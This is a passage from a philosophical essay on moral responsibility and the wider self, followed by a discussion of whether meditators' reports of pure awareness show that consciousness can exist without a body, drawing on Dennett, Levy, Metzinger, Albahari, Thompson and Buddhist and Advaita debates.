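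If the test requires only willingness, the story refutes it. Dennett could say that the man ought not to accept his punishment because he had no way of knowing whose cup it was, but then the man's ignorance excuses him, rather than anything to do with acceptance. The case doesn't count against the wider self, because the man was awake when he picked up the cup and his conscious and unconscious processes were both working normally.

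### Deserving punishment

Morris argues more generally that a wider self can't deserve punishment. He distinguishes punishing people because it does some good, such as deterring others, from punishing them because they deserve it, whether or not it does any good. Dennett's account supports the first kind of punishment, but so do many philosophers who deny that we have free will, so Morris concludes that Dennett differs from them only in his choice of words. He thinks that when people want a criminal to get what he deserves, they want to punish a boss they imagine inside his head, who consciously gives the orders. Since Dennett denies that this boss exists, Morris argues, his account leaves nobody who could deserve punishment.

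Morris may be right that many people imagine an inner boss, but the boss wouldn't make them responsible in the deepest sense, even if he existed. Suppose a thief had a small conscious self that started all his actions. We could still ask why it chose to steal when another would not have. Either its character and circumstances led it to, or nothing did. If nothing did, the choice was an accident. If its character did, it got that character from somewhere, and it didn't choose its first character. Galen Strawson has long argued that people could be responsible in the deepest sense only if they had made themselves, which is impossible. His argument applies equally whether the self is a witness, a brain or a whole organism.

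Neither the wider self nor the narrow self justifies punishing people simply because they deserve it. Morris is right that Dennett leaves this problem unsolved, but the problem is about causes and character, not about where a person's boundaries lie. With the wider self, we can still say that the thief stole the wallet, and we don't have to blame his neurons instead of him.

### Which unconscious processes are mine?

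If a tennis stroke counts as something a person does and a seizure doesn't, we need a way to tell them apart other than asking whether the person was conscious of what produced them. Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that a person is responsible for an action only if she is aware of the facts that make it good or bad. She doesn't have to be thinking about those facts at the time, but they must be available for her to use without special effort.

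Under this condition, consciousness matters even if it doesn't start our actions. If a man takes a wallet from a coat he knows isn't his, then on Levy's view it doesn't matter whether brain activity began to move his hand before he was aware of deciding. Parks's case is different because he didn't have access, in a way that could stop him, to the fact that the woman in front of him was his mother-in-law and would die if he went on.

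Levy explains this with global workspace theory. Conscious information is widely available in the brain, so it interacts with the rest of what a person believes and cares about, and she can hold back if it conflicts with something she values. Unconscious information can trigger a habit without this check. An action therefore reflects her as a whole if it has passed the check, and otherwise may reflect only the habit.

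This suggests that an unconscious process counts as part of what I do to the extent that it responds to the rest of what I notice, know and want. Dennett gives the example of saying "thank you" from habit. He is unaware of what makes him say it, but he would stop himself if he had a reason not to say it. A person having a seizure can't stop it, whatever reasons they have to. Most cases fall between these two. The people round the moving table pushed it in a way that served their hope that it would move, but they would probably have stopped if they had known they were pushing.

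It is harder to say whether a decision is someone's own when unconscious bias shapes it. Suppose a manager prefers a male applicant to an equally good woman. She sincerely believes she chose him for his experience, but an unconscious bias made the difference. Levy thinks she isn't directly responsible for discriminating, since she didn't know she was doing so. Clark (2013), in *Experience and Autonomy*, worries about such cases more than about Libet's. He distinguishes the self a person would endorse, whose reasons she would be ready to defend in public, from the rest of her, and thinks biases can make her act against that endorsed self. But he thinks the biases are still hers, even if she hates them, because she is more than her endorsed self.

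The two views are compatible if we separate whose act it was from how much blame it deserves. The manager made the choice, and she would have made a different one if the man had admitted to stealing from his last employer, so the choice as a whole responded to her reasons even though the bias did not. She may deserve little blame for it the first time. Once somebody shows her the pattern, she can take precautions, such as removing the names from applications. If she doesn't, Levy can hold her responsible for that.

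The sleepwalker is a more awkward case for the organism view than for its rivals. If Parks was his awareness, he was absent when his mother-in-law died, but if he was an organism, he was there and he drove the car, since the organism moved as a whole and contained no one else. A defender of the organism view should accept this and say that Parks killed her but was not to blame. This also seems closer to how Parks saw it, since he drove to a police station with his hands badly cut and told the officers he thought he had killed some people.

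## Do experiences of pure awareness show that consciousness can stand alone?

Some meditators report that they remained aware after their thoughts, sensations and even their sense of being somebody fell away. This is roughly the opposite of sleepwalking, in which a person can drive a car while seeming to be aware of nothing. The meditators' reports of pure awareness are the strongest evidence for treating consciousness as something in its own right. If awareness continues after a person stops thinking, sensing and acting, it may seem never to have depended on any of these.

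### What meditators report

One meditator said of pure awareness, "As if the pause between thoughts grows very long, but without waiting." The philosopher Metzinger (2024) collects more than 500 such descriptions in *The Elephant and the Blind*. They come from an online survey that Gamma and Metzinger (2021) analysed in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*.

Early in 2020, 3,627 people responded to the survey. More than nine in ten of the 2,466 who answered the opening question said they had experienced pure awareness at least once. This is weak evidence of how common the experience is, because the invitations went to committed meditators and meditation groups. Each respondent picked one such experience and used a slider to answer 92 questions about it, for example about the extent to which they had thoughts, a sense of self or an experience of time. The 1,403 people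 who gave usable answers had a median age of 52, and about three quarters of them meditated regularly.

Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and settled on twelve groups. People who reported time, effort and desire tended to report less peace and silence (a correlation of −0.40) and less of an emptiness without a sense of self (−0.30). Two questions about whether a passive or impersonal observer seemed to be present formed their own group, which was almost uncorrelated with the emptiness group (0.07) and weakly correlated with time, effort and desire (0.25). These correlations are small, and people may understand "observer" differently. But if meditation left only an inner witness, we would expect the sense of a witness to be strongest when the sense of self had gone.

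The survey doesn't show that anyone was aware of consciousness alone, because its instructions allowed respondents to report any state with a quality of "consciousness itself", whether or not other contents were present. The answers were also imprecise. Two questions about "radiance" were almost identical, but about half of the respondents gave answers that differed by more than 10 points out of 100.

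Brain scans show that meditators' brains remain active in such states. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (2025) describes scans of people moving through eight successive states of jhāna, a Buddhist form of deep absorption. Their brain activity changed in a similar way each time, although thought and sensation were greatly reduced. It is harder to say which part of the change is due to awareness itself, because, as *Without birth, without death* (2025) points out, the change might be due to the bliss or visions that accompany awareness, or to years of practice.

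Reports of an empty mind can also mean different things. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* (2025) examined moments when awake people said their minds had gone blank. At these moments, distant parts of the cortex shared less information and the brain registered outside events less well. Perhaps these people were briefly not conscious at all, rather than conscious without any particular content.

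### The witness in dreamless sleep

Advaita Vedānta, a school of Hindu philosophy whose most famous teacher, Śaṅkara, lived in the eighth century, holds that one unchanging consciousness witnesses every experience. It has no parts or location, and it is what each of us really is. On this view, bodies appear in consciousness, so consciousness doesn't need a body.

One of the school's arguments begins with a remark people make in the morning, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything." Thompson, in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, explains how it goes:

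1. A woman who wakes from dreamless sleep knows that she slept peacefully and knew nothing.
2. She knows this from memory.
3. People can remember only what they have experienced.
4. So she was conscious during dreamless sleep, although she had no thoughts, images or sensations.

Philosophers of the rival Nyāya school rejected the second step. They said that she works it out, since she knows that her senses and mind had shut down. The Advaitins answered that a blank in her memory doesn't prove there was a blank at the time. It doesn't prove that she was conscious either. Modern sleep research gives another reason for caution, because people with insomnia often insist that they were awake when recordings show they were asleep. Thompson replies that the argument needs only some truthful memories of dreamless sleep, but the two schools disagree about whether there are any. Even if the Advaitins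 are right that she was conscious without objects, she still had a living body all night.

### Albahari's deprivation tank

The philosopher Miri Albahari defends Advaita in *Perennial Idealism* (2019). She agrees with G. E. Moore, whom James had criticised, that we can detect consciousness itself. She calls what we detect "witness-consciousness", the awareness in which thoughts and sensations come and go.

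Albahari asks us to imagine a tank that removes a person's experiences one at a time. Sights, sounds and bodily feelings go first, then every thought, memory, desire and emotion. After each loss, we can imagine the witness remaining. Albahari admits that our intuitions are less clear when the last item goes, but she sees no contradiction in supposing that awareness remains. It would seem timeless, boundless and without a subject, because it would have nothing to mark the passage of time and no point of view from which things appeared. She argues that since consciousness is by nature something experienced, if it could conceivably be experienced this way, then it could conceivably be this way.

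Albahari adds that mystics from different religions, including Śaṅkara and the medieval Christian Meister Eckhart, seem to describe such a consciousness. If it were the ground of the whole world, nobody would have to explain how unconscious matter produces experience. She doesn't claim to have proved any of this, or even that people can have the experience she describes. She also concedes that her theory has a serious problem explaining how something with no parts or qualities could appear as a world full of people and tables.

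The tank example gives us no reason to think that awareness would survive the final loss just because it survives the earlier ones. If you remove the notes of a tune one by one, some of the tune may be left for a long time, but none is left after you remove the last. The example doesn't show that awareness would end at the final step either, and some meditators say that they have been through something very like that step.

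Even if meditators are right that they have experienced pure awareness, we can't always infer what awareness is from how it seemed to them. For some features we can. If a meditator's awareness seemed peaceful to her, it was peaceful. But if she closed her eyes at nine o'clock and opened them at twenty past, an experience that seemed timeless to her lasted no more than twenty minutes. Likewise, the experience may have depended on her body even if her body didn't appear in it, just as a photograph depends on a camera it doesn't show. Her brainstem was keeping her awake before she sat down to meditate, though she wasn't aware of it then.

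Even if consciousness positively seemed to a mystic to be independent of his body, he could be wrong about that as well. In an out-of-body experience, a person may feel that she is near the ceiling, looking down at herself. Thompson (2016) notes in *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being* that researchers can produce many features of these experiences by stimulating parts of the brain or using virtual reality.

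Albahari could reply that the clock, the ceiling and the brain are appearances in consciousness, so nobody can use them as evidence against her without assuming her theory is false. This reply is consistent, but it means the meditators' experiences fit her theory and its rivals equally well, so she has to defend it on other grounds, such as its answer to the hard problem.

Metzinger draws a different conclusion from the reports. He claims that consciousness can exist without any first-person perspective, and so may not be a subjective phenomenon, though he takes a broadly scientific view of the mind and doesn't argue that awareness can exist without the brain. Given Williford's distinction, the meditator may have lost the subject to which things seem to appear, but it doesn't follow that nobody had the experience. A person was meditating and later described the experience in a questionnaire.

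Gamma and Metzinger also propose that the feeling of wakefulness in these states may represent a person's own ability to attend and to orient herself in space and time. If so, pure awareness has content, and that content concerns something a living organism can do.

### The Buddhist reply

Buddhists have long accused the Advaitins of turning awareness into a thing. On the usual Buddhist account, each moment of consciousness depends on its own conditions and then gives way to another. Because the moments follow closely and resemble one another, people imagine a single lasting witness behind them, much as they see one moving figure in the separate frames of a film. Thompson thinks neuroscience gives some support to the idea of discrete moments. He adds that there must also be a background awareness that changes more slowly, unlike the Advaitins' witness, which does not change at all.

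Early Buddhists also held that every moment of consciousness involves feeling and perception. They described a rare meditative attainment in which both stop, and they held that consciousness then stops too, leaving no bare witness. Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men who said they could enter such a state at will. Each tried to stay in it during three fifteen-minute runs, pressing a button as he began to enter it and again when he came out. For comparison, the men silently recalled the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives.

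During the reported absence of experience, activity in neighbouring spots of the brain became more alike in areas that process the senses and less alike in areas that combine many kinds of information. Yang and colleagues conclude that experience can stop without a general shutdown of the brain. The evidence that it stopped is what three men said afterwards, and they may have forgotten experiences they had. Some of the differences in brain activity may also come from comparing a quiet mind with a busy one. But if the men are right, their bodies went on without awareness, and nobody has yet recorded awareness going on without a body.

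Albahari thinks Buddhists and Advaitins disagree less than most scholars suppose. She reads the Buddha as denying only a personal, eternal self, which Śaṅkara also denied, and she cites an early discourse that mentions something "not-born" and "not-conditioned". Many interpreters, including Thompson, read the Buddha as rejecting the Advaitins' idea altogether.

Some Buddhists themselves gave awareness a special standing. Philosophers of the Yogācāra school, which dates from about the fourth century, believed in a "store consciousness" that continues through dreamless sleep. They held that the objects we seem to perceive are constructions of the mind, but that the flow of consciousness that constructs them is real. Philosophers of the Madhyamaka or "Middle Way" school, which goes back to Nāgārjuna in about the second century, replied that this was the same mistake. They held that everything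 is "empty", meaning that nothing is what it is independently of everything else. If a table is less than fully real because it depends on a mind, so is a moment of awareness, because it depends on there being something to be aware of, just as being a father depends on having a child.

The Yogācārins answered that awareness reveals itself, as a lamp lights itself as well as the room. Otherwise, they said, nobody could remember both a thing and having seen it. The Madhyamaka philosophers replied that a lamp is never in the dark, so it has nothing in itself to light up, and that a knife cannot cut itself. In the eighth century, Śāntideva explained the memory of seeing by comparing it to a rat bite. A victim who didn't notice the bite may realise when he falls ill that he was bitten, and a person may likewise realise later that she was seeing.

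The comparison with a knife that cannot cut itself proves little, because some things do act on themselves, as when a doctor treats her own cold. The point about dependence is much stronger. Even if a lamp lights itself, it still needs oil, so awareness could be aware of itself and still depend on a body. The Madhyamaka argument also applies to organisms, since they depend on food, air and parents. This is compatible with the view that the organism is what is conscious, because that view doesn't require the organism to be independent.

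### Can anyone report it?

The argument so far has assumed that meditators describe their experiences accurately. In 1978 the scholar of religion Steven Katz denied that anybody has a pure experience, one that beliefs and concepts have not shaped. He thought Christian and Hindu mystics have different experiences because their training shapes the experience itself, not just how they describe it. Robert Forman objected that Katz had assumed this about all experience without arguing for it. Forman thought that a "pure conscious experience" was fairly common, and if such a state has no content, it is hard to see what a tradition could have shaped. Albahari also rejects Katz's assumption, but she suspects that the state Forman describes still contains a faint sense of self that the meditator fails to notice. Since Forman and Albahari both believe in pure awareness but disagree about which states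 are pure, a meditator's own assurance can't settle whether a state is pure.

Katz's point is strongest when it concerns descriptions. Gamma and Metzinger warn that the teachings a meditator has absorbed may "contaminate" the answers. They drew their questions from earlier writings and from advanced meditators, mostly in the Vipassana and Zen traditions. Nearly half of the respondents called themselves spiritual but not religious, yet many of them had probably read the same books. Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never heard of pure awareness.

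Memory raises another difficulty, because it is odd for someone to remember an experience as hers if it included no sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger suggest that people may add the "I" when they recall the state, though nobody has tested this. Albahari considers the objection that the state would contain nothing to remember. She replies that pure awareness may not need memory, because it has its own kind of knowing, which continues when thoughts and sensations return. But then the meditator is describing an awareness she has now, together with her thoughts and sensations, which tells us little about what it was like without them.

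### The self as a process

Thompson accepts that the sense of self can fade while awareness goes on, and he explains this without positing a witness. He thinks the self is a process, which he compares to dancing. This process, which the Indian traditions call "I-making", consists of experiencing some of what one is aware of as "I" or "mine". A carpenter planing a door experiences herself as a body at work. If her mind wanders to next summer, she identifies instead with an imagined self on the beach. The boundary between herself and the world dissolves as she falls asleep and returns when she dreams.

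So when a meditator's sense of self disappears, she hasn't uncovered a truer self or discovered that she never had a self. Thompson rejects the view that the self is an illusion created by the brain, which he calls "neuro-nihilism". According to Closer To Truth's summary, he draws on Nāgārjuna to argue that people who hold this view still assume a real self would have to be a thing that exists by its own nature. But a self doesn't have to be an object to be real, just as a dance is real without being one.

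The Dalai Lama believes that pure awareness doesn't need a brain. Thompson disagreed with him. He finds no scientific evidence for that belief and thinks that everything we know suggests the opposite. But Thompson isn't a materialist. He argues that scientists can never step outside consciousness to compare it with something else, and that it therefore makes no sense to explain it by matter that is wholly unlike experience. The first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Geologists can't step outside consciousness either, but they can still explain how mountains formed before anyone was there to see them.

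Thompson says that the "I" is no different from the process, as a dance is no different from the dancing. But a person is more than this process, because she still exists when it stops. A woman whose sense of self vanishes during a meditation session is in the room the whole time. The self, in Thompson's sense, is something she does for most of the day and can stop doing for a while.
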